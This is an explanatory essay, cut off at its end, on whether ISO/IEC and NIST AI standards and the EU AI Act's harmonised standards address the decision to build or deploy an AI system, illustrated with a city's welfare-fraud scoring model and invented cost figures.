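# Why technical standards leave out the decision to deploy AI, and what the omission costs

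## Technical standards and the decision to deploy

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules or guidance for repeated use, such as how thick a cable must be, how a laboratory should calibrate its scales or how a company should run its quality checks. Following one is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. Standards bodies now write standards for artificial intelligence on topics such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They have written much less about the deployment decision, the earlier choice of whether an AI system should be built, put into use or kept in use at all.

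The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification for repeated application "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards bodies use a slightly different definition, which HZN, Croatia's national standards body, reproduces in *Concepts, terms, definitions*. It describes a standard as a document established by consensus and aimed at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". The benefits HZN lists are products better suited to their intended purposes, fewer barriers to trade and easier technical cooperation. Nobody has to judge the purpose itself to obtain any of these. However, a note to the definition adds that standards should aim at "optimum community benefits", which leaves some room for considering whether the purpose is a good one.

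### Who writes standards

The best-known international standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which dates from 1946. According to ISO, its national members nominate experts, who draft standards in technical committees, and the drafts then go to a vote. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish AI standards jointly under the label ISO/IEC. Europe has a parallel pair, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are also national bodies. Their joint committee on AI had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

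In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance on AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so both names cover the same systems for now. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs its own standards programme, and fields such as medicine and aviation have specialist bodies with much longer experience of dangerous products.

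Who takes part in setting the standards has itself become disputed. EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups to participate. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless called for more openness in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

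### A city and its welfare applications

Suppose a city's welfare office receives far more applications than its investigators can check. A supplier offers a model, trained on past cases, that scores each new application by how closely it resembles those that investigators judged fraudulent or mistaken. The office then investigates the applications with the highest scores. A person still decides every case, but applicants may have to wait for money while they are investigated, and many of them may have done nothing wrong.

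Before signing, the city can ask whether the model is accurate, fair to different groups of applicants, secure, and overseen by somebody competent. These are good questions, and standards committees have worked on them. EN 18286, the first European standard written for the EU's AI Act, covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Whether the city should score applications at all is a different question that comes before all of these.

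If the model finds fraud no better than random selection, the city has no reason to buy it. But even if the model passed every test, the city could still have grounds to refuse it. Fraud might cost the city little, random checks might catch nearly as much, or residents might think it wrong to treat a request for help as a reason for suspicion. A mediocre model, on the other hand, could be worth buying if it improves on investigators who currently follow hunches. In each case the city has to compare scoring applications with its alternatives, and a test of the model alone doesn't include that comparison.

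### Four kinds of document

Several types of standard could apply to the welfare model. HZN's *Types of standards* defines a product standard as one containing requirements that a product must meet "to establish its fitness for purpose". For this model, these might be a maximum error rate or a test for resistance to tampering. A process standard does the same for a procedure, such as how a developer labels training data or tests a model before release. In both definitions the purpose is already fixed, so an engineer can show that a model is fit for ranking applications by suspicion without anyone showing that the city should rank them.

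A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews its own performance. According to ISO's *General questions about management and services standards*, such standards help organisations "achieve specific objectives". The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. India adopted the text without deviations as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and CEN followed with a European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). A supplier that follows the standard will have an AI policy, risk assessments on file and a programme of internal audits, but the management system affects the quality of the supplier's welfare model only indirectly.

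The drafting rules in ISO (2018) divide management-system standards into "Type A", which contain requirements, and "Type B", which offer only guidelines. The distinction matters in practice because an auditor needs requirements to check against.

Voluntary frameworks are looser still, because they have no fixed list of requirements that an organisation can pass or fail. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists outcomes to aim for and actions to consider, and an organisation uses those that suit its situation. The name "voluntary framework" is a little misleading, since product, process and management-system standards are voluntary too.

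### How a voluntary text gains force

Ignoring a voluntary standard is not in itself illegal, and the pressure to follow one usually comes from customers. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, so that a supplier that departs from it is in breach. A supplier can also pay an outside body to check it against the standard's requirements and certify it. ISO does not issue certificates and refers companies to external certification bodies. Such checking is called conformity assessment, whether an outsider or the organisation itself does it. Public procurement can combine contract and certificate. If a city accepts bids only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier needs one to win the contract.

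Lawmakers can go further by copying the content of a standard into a binding rule, or referring to it there, which creates what HZN calls a technical regulation. The EU has a less direct method, which matters most for AI. The AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems are fairly general. (In the EU, the city's model would probably count as high-risk, since the category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits.) The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in the detail, and sets the deadline and what the standards must cover. The two organizations have a month to accept or refuse. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt a text.

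Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the European Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The text is then a "harmonised standard", and a system that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. A supplier may choose another route, but it must then make its own case that it meets the law.

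EN 18286, which concerns quality management, was the first standard to come through this procedure. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The Commission's request, made in May 2023, had set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that date and an extension to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The missing standards were one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Legislators delayed part of a binding law to wait for standards that nobody has to follow, which is strong evidence that the word "voluntary" understates their influence.

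The presumption covers only part of the Act. EN 18286 helps companies comply with Article 17, on quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. In its request for standards, the European Commission ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Legislators decided for themselves which practices to forbid, in Article 5, and left the standards bodies to work out how companies should build and manage the high-risk systems that the law allows.

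### Building, using and keeping a system

The deployment decision has three parts, and different people may take them years apart. They decide whether to build the model, whether to put it into use, and later whether to keep using it, though it may also be left running without a decision. If the city buys a finished product, the supplier has already decided to build it, probably with many cities in mind. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the abstract of EN 18286, which gives the standard's main audience as organisations "placing on the market or putting into service" high-risk systems, a description that fits the supplier well. A city that only buys and uses the model is not the main intended reader, although it is the party that knows its applicants.

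The available evidence changes at each stage. Before anyone builds the model, there is nothing to test, so the argument has to be about its purpose and the alternatives. Before the office uses it, there are test results. After a year of use, there are real outcomes, but by then the office may have reassigned the staff who selected cases by hand, which makes it harder to stop using the model.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines non-development as an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as a decision to stop building or using one. Non-deployment is a decision not to put a system into use, whether or not anyone has built it. The terms overlap somewhat. A city that cancels its model halfway through testing, for example, has both abandoned it and declined to deploy it. None of the terms implies that the decision was right. Chappidi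 and Singh point out that abandonment can spare people a system that does not work, but it can also deprive them of one that would have helped.

Researchers, like standards bodies, have paid little attention to decisions about whether to deploy AI. Chappidi and Singh found that work on responsible AI mostly concerns systems already in use. They identify two earlier empirical studies as key. One, on American public agencies, found that pressure from outside organisations is a critical influence on whether an agency creates or adopts an AI tool. The other examined 40 public cases of AI systems being abandoned, most of them after deployment and because of real or potential harm. Much less is known about systems that were proposed but never built.

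### The common risk process

Standards on AI risk generally follow the same procedure, with small variations. The organisation first sets the context, which covers what it is trying to achieve, whom its activity affects, and its risk criteria, the limits it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, and evaluates the results against the criteria. It treats the risks that exceed them, and it keeps monitoring, returning to earlier steps when circumstances change. The city might identify a risk that the model wrongly flags people with irregular incomes, estimate how many it would flag and how much a delayed payment would harm them, decide that this is too much, and add a second human check. The organisation sets out its purpose in the first step, before it has identified any risks. A decision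 not to go ahead would most naturally come at the treatment step. European committees are still settling their own version for AI, and the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May 2026.

### Exclusion or delegation

The thesis examined here is that technical standards leave out the decision to deploy, and that this omission harms people. Definitions based on fitness for purpose support it, as does a first AI Act standard written mainly for organisations that are already bringing a system to market. But ISO's risk vocabulary includes not starting an activity among the ways to treat a risk, and NIST's framework includes a go/no-go decision. On paper, at least, an organisation could follow these texts faithfully and still decide not to deploy.

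That suggests standards bodies may have delegated the decision rather than excluded it. They may have left it to the organisation, which chooses its own objectives and risk criteria, or to the state. ISO's *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) says that governmental authorities establish public policy and that standards sometimes support it. The AI Act follows the same division between Article 5 and the articles on high-risk systems.

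If the standards exclude the decision to deploy, the city can at least see that it must raise the question elsewhere, such as in a council debate. If they delegate the decision, someone is responsible for it, but that person may not know this and may have no test to apply. The supplier can assume that the city has considered whether to score applications, the city can assume that the supplier's certificate settles the matter, and the council can assume that a system the law permits needs no further argument.

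## What ISO/IEC and NIST standards say about whether a system should exist

Whether standards exclude the deployment decision or delegate it depends on their exact wording. The most important text to check is ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that a city is most likely to see in a supplier's bid. Catalogues list it as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). CEN approved the text as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", and national bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

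ISO standards use "shall" for requirements, which an auditor can check, "should" for recommendations, and "can" for possibilities. The standard would cover the deployment decision if it required an organisation to give a reason for building or using a system, compare it with not building it, or stop when an assessment turned out badly.

### Scope and objectives in ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 1, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, defines the intended user as an organisation "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems". The standard is meant to help that organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". Read literally, this excludes a city that has no AI and is wondering whether it needs any. A city that already runs a chatbot could apply the same management system to its next proposal. The clause can therefore cover a decision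 about whether to deploy a particular system, but it is written for organisations that have already chosen to provide or use AI.

The definitions describe an objective as a "result to be achieved", and a note adds that AI objectives "are set by the organization". Clause 6.2 requires these objectives to be consistent with the organisation's own AI policy, measurable if practicable, monitored and updated. The welfare office could adopt the objective of finding a fifth more fraud per investigator, which is measurable and easy to monitor. It would not have to show that this objective was worth pursuing, or that scoring applications was a sensible way to pursue it.

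Clause 4.1 requires the organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems. The notes list legal prohibitions and "culture, traditions, values, norms and ethics" as possible considerations, but notes are not requirements. Under clause 4.2, the organisation must also identify its interested parties and what they need or expect. Interested parties include anyone who is affected by a decision, or believes they are, so welfare applicants would qualify. But the organisation decides which of their requirements it will address. If applicants objected to any scoring at all, the city could record the objection and take no further action.

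Under clause 4.3, the organisation also sets the boundaries of its management system, as long as it considers these issues and requirements and puts the result in writing. The system may cover only part of the organisation, according to a note to the definition of "top management". A supplier's certificate could therefore cover its medical products but not its welfare models, so a buyer needs to read the scope as well as the certificate.

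### Assessing, treating and accepting risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to establish risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but it sets no numerical thresholds and lists no unacceptable harms. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". It analyses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, compares the results with its criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. The analysis includes harm to applicants, but only as a consequence of risks the organisation identified from its own objectives.

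Another problem is that the standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expects. Some objections to the welfare model have nothing to do with uncertainty. If residents think it wrong to treat a request for help as a reason for suspicion, the model does what they object to whenever it works as planned. That outcome is certain, so it fits poorly in a list of risks. A note lets organisations use their own sector's definition of risk instead, which may help. The separate impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 helps more, because it must cover the consequences of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse".

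Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to select "appropriate AI risk treatment options" but doesn't list any. It neither mentions nor rules out risk avoidance, which ISO's general risk guidance, ISO 31000, includes. The remaining steps make sense mainly for a system that is going ahead. The organisation determines which controls it needs, checks them against the list in Annex A, writes a "statement of applicability" justifying the inclusion or exclusion of each control, and draws up a treatment plan. So it has to explain why it left out a control on event logs, for example, but not why it wants the system. Finally, designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risks, and the standard sets no upper limit on what they may accept.

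Suppose the city's impact assessment finds that the model will delay payments to hundreds of eligible families. The city must document this and consider it in the risk assessment. It can show the result to the families or their representatives, but it doesn't have to. After the risk assessment comes treatment, and a manager can then accept whatever risk is left. Clause 8 requires the city to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when somebody proposes significant changes. If a treatment doesn't work, the city must review it and update the plan. The city could repeat this process many times without ever being required to stop.

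Refusing to deploy would also be compatible with all of this. A city with strict criteria could conclude at the treatment step that no control is good enough and drop the model, while a more tolerant city could go ahead with the same model. Neither city's auditor would have grounds for complaint.

### The controls in Annexes A and B

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Control A.6.2.5 comes closest to blocking a deployment. An organisation that adopts it must write a deployment plan and "ensure that appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Annex B suggests that these requirements might include passing tests, reaching performance figures and getting management approval. If the city had required the model to flag no more than one honest applicant in fifty, and it flagged one in ten in testing, deploying it would break the city's own rule,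 and an auditor could report that. This does constrain the city, but the city writes the rule and could have written a looser one. A limit on errors also can't stop the deployment of an accurate model that has a bad purpose.

Annex B also comes closest to requiring a reason for building a system. An organisation "should document the rationale for developing an AI system and its goals", including why it wants the system. The examples of reasons are a business case, a customer request and government policy. The welfare office could follow this guidance by writing that the council had asked for the model. The organisation should revisit its requirements if the system fails to operate as intended or if new information arises. The only example given is that developing the system may become "unfeasible from a financial perspective".

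The most direct reference to the deployment decision is in B.9.2, on the use of AI systems. An organisation can have many considerations "for determining whether to use a particular AI system", and it should be clear about them. The examples are required approvals, cost, approved sourcing and legal requirements. They don't include the effect on the people the system will judge, though an organisation could add it. The list on human oversight in B.9.3 does include considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate.

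Neither annex contains a comparison with not building the system. Under the closest passage, B.6.2.6 on operation and monitoring, an organisation should consider how non-AI systems or processes perform and use this as "potentially relevant context" for its performance criteria. The city might find that investigators following their hunches uncover fraud in one case out of six, and require the model to do better. That would be useful, but the city would be using the old method as a benchmark for the model without considering whether to keep it instead.

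When something goes wrong, the guidance mostly recommends repair. If a supplier's system affects people in ways that conflict with the organisation's approach to responsible AI, the organisation should require the supplier to take corrective action. If correct use of a system raises concerns about its impact, the organisation should tell the relevant staff and the supplier. An organisation whose system can't meet its evaluation criteria should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", and reconsidering could mean giving the system up. Annex B is officially "normative", but organisations do not have to document or justify leaving its guidance out.

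### Two companion standards

ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on AI risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it for advice on how much risk an organisation is willing to take and on how to combine impact analysis with risk management. These references are in notes, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following ISO/IEC 23894. The guidance builds on ISO 31000, so it includes the option of avoiding a risk by not starting the activity, but it leaves the organisation to decide when to use that option.

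ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. It covers setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, which could strongly affect the decision to deploy. A city could use such a threshold to refuse a whole category of systems, such as any that score people who ask for help, or only to send those systems to a more senior manager for approval. Again, the organisation sets the threshold and chooses what happens when a system crosses it.

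### NIST's go/no-go decision

NIST's voluntary framework is much more direct. It divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it describes the system's context and whom the system might affect. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it responds to them. Organisations can take the functions in a different order, though NIST expects most to begin with Map once Govern is in place.

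In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the deployment decision comes at the end of Map, when an organisation should know enough for an "initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop, or deploy" the system. If it decides to proceed, it moves on to Measure and Manage. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the framework places this decision before anything has been built or tested, when stopping would waste little money or work. The organisation should also have most of the information it needs by then, because the outcomes under Map include documenting the system's purpose, business value, expected benefits, and financial and non-financial costs, as well as the size and likelihood of its effects on people.

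The decision comes up again in NIST's outcome MANAGE 1.1, where the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Because NIST lists these separately, the organisation could find that a system does exactly what its designers intended and still decide against it. The city, for example, could accept the supplier's accuracy figures for the welfare model and still refuse the model.

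In its discussion of trustworthiness, NIST (2023) says the decision to deploy should rest on a system's trustworthy characteristics and its relative "risks, impacts, costs, and benefits", with input from a broad set of interested parties. The list is sensible, but NIST doesn't say how much each factor should count. NIST also makes it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. Within an organisation, the framework makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk, but when organisations share a responsibility, as the city and its supplier do, each can easily leave it to the other.

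Another outcome, MANAGE 2.1, adds the comparison that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The organisation considers the resources it needs to manage the risks, "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". The city would have to consider random checks or hiring another investigator. However, the alternatives are meant to make harmful impacts smaller or less likely, and they come up after the initial decision to go ahead. NIST does not list doing nothing among them. An organisation could choose to make the comparison earlier, since Map includes comparing expected benefits and costs with "appropriate benchmarks".

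### Risk tolerance and the duty to stop

A go/no-go decision requires a limit on acceptable risk. NIST calls this risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organisations should follow the limits that laws, sectors or professions have already established, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet suit some contexts, because the level of tolerable risk there is unsettled.

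The framework contains the parts of a test for whether to deploy a system, but in different places. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance. Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is safe and that the "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". An organisation that applied both would have to hold back a system that exceeded its limit, but the framework is voluntary, so it could skip either one.

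NIST goes further in one passage, advising that development and deployment of a system with unacceptable levels of negative risk should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. With these examples in the text, an organisation could not easily set a very high risk tolerance and claim to be following the advice. But they describe extreme situations, and the stop lasts only until the risks are under control. The advice might apply to the welfare model if it had already left families without money for rent, but probably not at the proposal stage, when the city might object that the gain is small and the whole idea is unfair.

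### The Playbook's suggestions

NIST publishes an online companion to the framework, the Playbook, which lists suggested actions for each outcome. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The strongest suggestion about the deployment decision is in NIST's *Map*, under MAP 1.5, which says organisations should identify the "maximum allowable risk tolerance above which the system will not be deployed", or above which they will have to retire it early. Each organisation sets its own limit, but this is still a test for whether to deploy. NIST adds that go/no-go decisions can consider stakeholders' views but should remain independent of their "vested financial or reputational interests". If mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult, the organisation may consider a no-go for that reason alone. This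 is useful for new kinds of system, because a team could otherwise treat a lack of evidence about harm as permission to deploy.

Other suggestions under Map support refusal more generally. For MAP 1.3, NIST writes that organisations "can feel confident in performing risk avoidance" if the risks outweigh the advantages. For MAP 1.1, it suggests looking for non-AI or non-technology alternatives, including mostly manual methods, that would lead to more trustworthy outcomes. Another action for MAP 1.1 concerns the usefulness of the project as a whole, which is the city's central problem. It says that the organisation should define the system's task, purpose and benefits to inform considerations about "whether the utility of the project or its lack of", but the sentence is garbled and ends there.

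In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Fergusson (2023) reads Map as recommending that organisations choose non-AI solutions where these are more trustworthy, and that they stop deploying or decommission systems that exceed their maximum risk tolerance. This reading fits the text, but organisations set their own maximum, so a company with a high one could follow the recommendation without ever refusing a system.

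The suggestions for MANAGE 1.1 are weaker, although this is where an organisation determines whether to proceed. NIST's *Manage* begins with the observation that AI may not be the right solution for a given problem, and that organisations normally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits. It then offers five suggested actions:

- consider the characteristics of trustworthy AI when evaluating risks and benefits
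- use the results of testing when considering risk treatment
- track risks and benefits throughout the system's life
- assess and document its performance and the trade-offs
- evaluate those trade-offs against real-world uses and impacts

An organisation could do all of this well and still not know which result should lead it to refuse. The actions don't cover who makes the determination, how large a benefit has to be or how to record a refusal. A team that skipped MAP 1.5 would find nothing under MANAGE 1.1 to replace it.

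The references for MANAGE 1.1 do include a work on exactly this question, *When not to design, build, or deploy*, by Solon Barocas, Asia Biega, Benjamin Fish and colleagues. It comes from the proceedings of a 2020 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In Map, NIST lists it as the only entry under the heading "When not to deploy". NIST deserves some credit for pointing to the question, but the work is a one-page outline for a discussion session and can't supply the missing test.

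NIST is more definite about switching off a running system. For several outcomes under Manage, it suggests that organisations decommission systems that exceed their risk tolerances. For MANAGE 2.4, it lists circumstances in which deactivating a system may be necessary, including risks above the tolerance threshold, mitigation beyond the organisation's capacity, and mitigation that would not meet legal or other standards. These would be equally good reasons not to start. If NIST repeated the list under MANAGE 1.1, organisations would have something close to a test for deciding whether to proceed.

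NIST has an opportunity to do so because it is revising the framework. According to notices on its website, it will update the Playbook afterwards. It has not published the new text, so the 2023 wording of all these passages still stands, and it is too early to tell whether the revision will strengthen, weaken or keep the go/no-go decision.

### A simulated test of the framework

Even when a test is clear, its result has to reach somebody who can act on it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) studied this problem in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, a George Washington University paper dated 2 July. They used language models to play the staff of a consumer lender, and gave each simulated employee NIST's framework and a problem to solve with it.

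The researchers varied three things. The employee was a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of the system. The system was either a conventional model that scored loan risk or a language-model "copilot" that helped people assess applications. The problem was a poorly justified decision against a borrower, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or a gradual drift into relying on the system too much. GPT-5.5 wrote five responses for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model scored all 120 against a fixed rubric.

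All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work suited to it and identifying who was responsible for what. They differed by role on what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning whether the work improved the organisation's ability to see a problem, decide about it and correct it. All 30 responses from top executives met that standard, as did 18 of 30 from line executives, 6 of 30 from middle managers and 3 of 30 from system owners.

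Fewer responses met the scorer's criterion that the work would plausibly reduce a risk. Only 22 of the 120 passed, 17 for the conventional model and 5 for the copilot. The framework fitted the conventional model better because that model had scores, thresholds and error reports that people could monitor and change. Much of the copilot's risk came from how staff relied on it. None of the 20 responses about over-reliance on the copilot passed, even though most described the system well enough for the framework to fit it.

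Simons and Broniatowski attribute the differences between roles to authority. People close to a system may notice problems first but often can't pause it, while executives can pause it but see less of the detail. In the welfare office, an investigator might notice that the model keeps flagging seasonal workers but have no power to switch it off. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Answers earned credit for connecting a problem to somebody with the authority to act, so roles with little authority started at a disadvantage. The researchers also caution that they simulated staff instead of observing them, studied only one industry and used an unvalidated scoring method. They think real employees would know less about their organisation than the simulated ones did, in which case the true results could be worse.

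All three problems concerned a system already in use, so the study is more informative about abandoning a system than about deciding not to develop one. Its advice to NIST is relevant to both. Simons and Broniatowski recommend that a playbook connect each activity to the decision it improves, the person who interprets the evidence, the authority needed to act and the options available. For MANAGE 1.1, that would mean identifying who can stop development or deployment, and on what grounds.

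### Silent, naming or deciding

A single verdict on each document would be misleading because its passages treat the deployment decision differently. Some don't mention it, some mention it without giving a test for it, and some state a condition under which an organisation should not proceed. In most passages that state a condition, the organisation sets the limit itself, so two cities could follow the same text and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

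| Text | Class | Basis | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 1 to 10 | Silent | No required reason, comparison with not building, or stop after a bad assessment | Nobody; managers accept the residual risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A, deployment control | Decides it, for readiness to release | The system must meet requirements before deployment, if the organisation adopts the control | The organisation |
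| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex B | Names it without a test | Recommends a documented rationale and clear considerations on whether to use a system | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Names it without a test | Takes over the option of risk avoidance from ISO 31000 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Names it without a test | Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, with no fixed consequence | The organisation |
| NIST framework, end of Map, MANAGE 1.1 and 2.1 | Names it without a test | Go/no-go decision, later determination whether to proceed, non-AI alternatives | Nobody |
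| NIST framework, MAP 1.5 with MEASURE 2.6 | Decides it, if the organisation applies both | Residual risk must not exceed the documented tolerance | The organisation |
| NIST framework, passage on unacceptable risk | Decides it, for extreme cases | Development and deployment stop until the risks are manageable | Partly NIST, through its examples |
| NIST Playbook, MAP 1.5 | Decides it | No deployment above a maximum risk tolerance | The organisation |
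| NIST Playbook, MANAGE 1.1 | Names it without a test | Suggested actions concern weighing, tracking and documenting | Nobody |
| NIST Playbook, other outcomes under Manage | Decides it, for systems in use | Decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances | The organisation |

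## Whether a risk process can end in a decision not to deploy

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to choose treatments for its risks but doesn't list any. ISO's general risk management vocabulary does list them, starting with "deciding not to start or continue with the activity". A risk process can therefore formally end in a decision not to deploy, but when it would do so in an organisation that would rather go ahead is less clear.

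### The option not to start

The current list is in ISO 31073, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). An organisation can treat a risk by:

- not starting, or not continuing, the activity that gives rise to it
- taking or increasing the risk to pursue an opportunity
- removing its source
- changing its likelihood
- changing its consequences
- sharing it with others, for example through insurance
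- retaining it "by informed decision"

According to a note, an organisation may base risk avoidance, the first of these, on its own evaluation of the risk, a legal obligation, or both.

The wording goes back to ISO Guide 73, from 2009. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment*, a collection of official definitions, reproduces nearly the same list from a 2014 ISO/IEC vocabulary for information security. It also contains shorter national definitions that leave out avoidance. A British civil protection lexicon, for example, describes treatment as determining which risks to control and which to tolerate at their present level, and does not include stopping as an option.

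ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) puts risk criteria before risk assessment, so an organisation that follows this order decides how much risk it will accept before it assesses the risk. However, the vocabulary doesn't rank the options for treating risk, so an organisation whose risk exceeds its criteria can stop the activity or retain the risk.

In *Risk assessment process*, a textbook chapter on workplace safety in New Zealand, Peace (2025) writes that an organisation must treat an unacceptable risk, "even if by making an informed decision to retain it" as it is. Retaining a risk therefore counts as treating it, though Peace adds that the safety regulator or a judge may find this highly unacceptable. An organisation might retain a risk because it lacks the money or technology to reduce it. It could also stop the activity, but the list of treatments does not require it to.

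### Four decision rules

Whether an organisation stops therefore depends on the rule it uses to turn an assessment into a decision, and there are at least four it might use. Let R be the residual risk, L the organisation's limit, B the benefit of deploying the system and H the harm.

1. **Fixed limit:** deploy only if R ≤ L. The organisation treats the risk until it is at or below the limit, and if it can't get there, it doesn't deploy.
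2. **Movable limit:** deploy if R ≤ L′, where the organisation may choose a higher limit, L′, after it has seen R. Retaining the risk by informed decision has the same effect as setting L′ equal to R.
3. **Net benefit:** deploy if B − H > 0.
4. **Best alternative:** deploy only if B − H for the system is greater than B − H for every alternative, including doing nothing.

ISO's vocabulary is compatible with all four. NIST suggests a maximum risk tolerance, above which an organisation will not deploy, but the limit can change. Under MANAGE 1.2, NIST also suggests that organisations regularly review their tolerances and "re-calibrate" them as needed, using what they learn from monitoring and assessment. An organisation could follow this by lowering its limit after a bad year, or by raising the limit because the system keeps exceeding it.

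These figures for the welfare model are invented. The city receives 10,000 applications a year, and 300 of them contain errors that would cost it money. As delivered, the model catches 180 of these errors and wrongly flags 620 people, or 6.2% of all applicants. The city treats the risk by raising the score at which the model flags an application and by adding a second human check. The model now catches 150 errors and wrongly flags 350 people, or 3.5%. In this example, the city can't lower that rate any further without making the model useless. Without the model, the office would check nothing, so not deploying it brings no gain and no loss.

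If the city has fixed the limit at 2%, it refuses the model. If a manager can change the limit, the manager might point out that treatment has already removed more than two-fifths of the wrongful flags, raise the limit to 4% and approve the same model for the same applicants.

Suppose the city gains €600 for each error it catches, and each wrongful flag costs €200 in staff time and harm to the applicant. The treated model gains €90,000 and costs €70,000, so the city deploys it for a net benefit of €20,000. Without treatment the model would have lost €16,000, so treatment was worthwhile.

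Suppose many of the errors are honest mistakes, and a clearer application form would correct 200 of them without flagging anybody. The form costs as much to run as the model, so the running costs cancel out. The form gains €120,000, and under the best-alternative rule the city refuses the model.

| Rule | Calculation for the treated model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed limit | 3.5% is above 2% | Refuse |
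| 2. Movable limit | 3.5% is below 4% | Deploy |
| 3. Net benefit | €90,000 − €70,000 = €20,000 | Deploy |
| 4. Best alternative | €20,000 is less than the form's €120,000 | Refuse |

Once the city has a better form, adding the model would make things worse. The form would leave 100 errors. If the model still caught half of those and still wrongly flagged 350 people, it would gain €30,000 and cost €70,000.

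A fixed limit can sometimes be the less humane rule, though. Offices usually have a method already, and investigators following hunches might wrongly flag 450 people a year. A 2% limit would then rule out a model that wrongly flagged 350. A note in ISO's vocabulary covers this problem by listing both taking an opportunity and not taking it as sources of risk. The best-alternative rule handles it better, because the present method is one of the options compared.

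### Conditions for a dependable refusal

An organisation with doubts about a system can decide not to deploy it under any of these rules. The process matters most when the organisation wants to deploy the system despite evidence against doing so. Changing the invented figures slightly shows what it would take for the process to still end in a decision not to deploy.

Doing nothing has to be among the options. Suppose a wrongful flag costs €300 instead of €200. The untreated model now loses €78,000 and the treated one loses €15,000. A project team that compares only these two versions will choose the treated model and correctly report that it reduced the harm. The team can see that it should choose neither only if it also considers doing nothing, which loses €0. Peace's conditions for successful treatment help here because they include having several options, testing assumptions, and allowing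 dissent and debate before anyone selects one.

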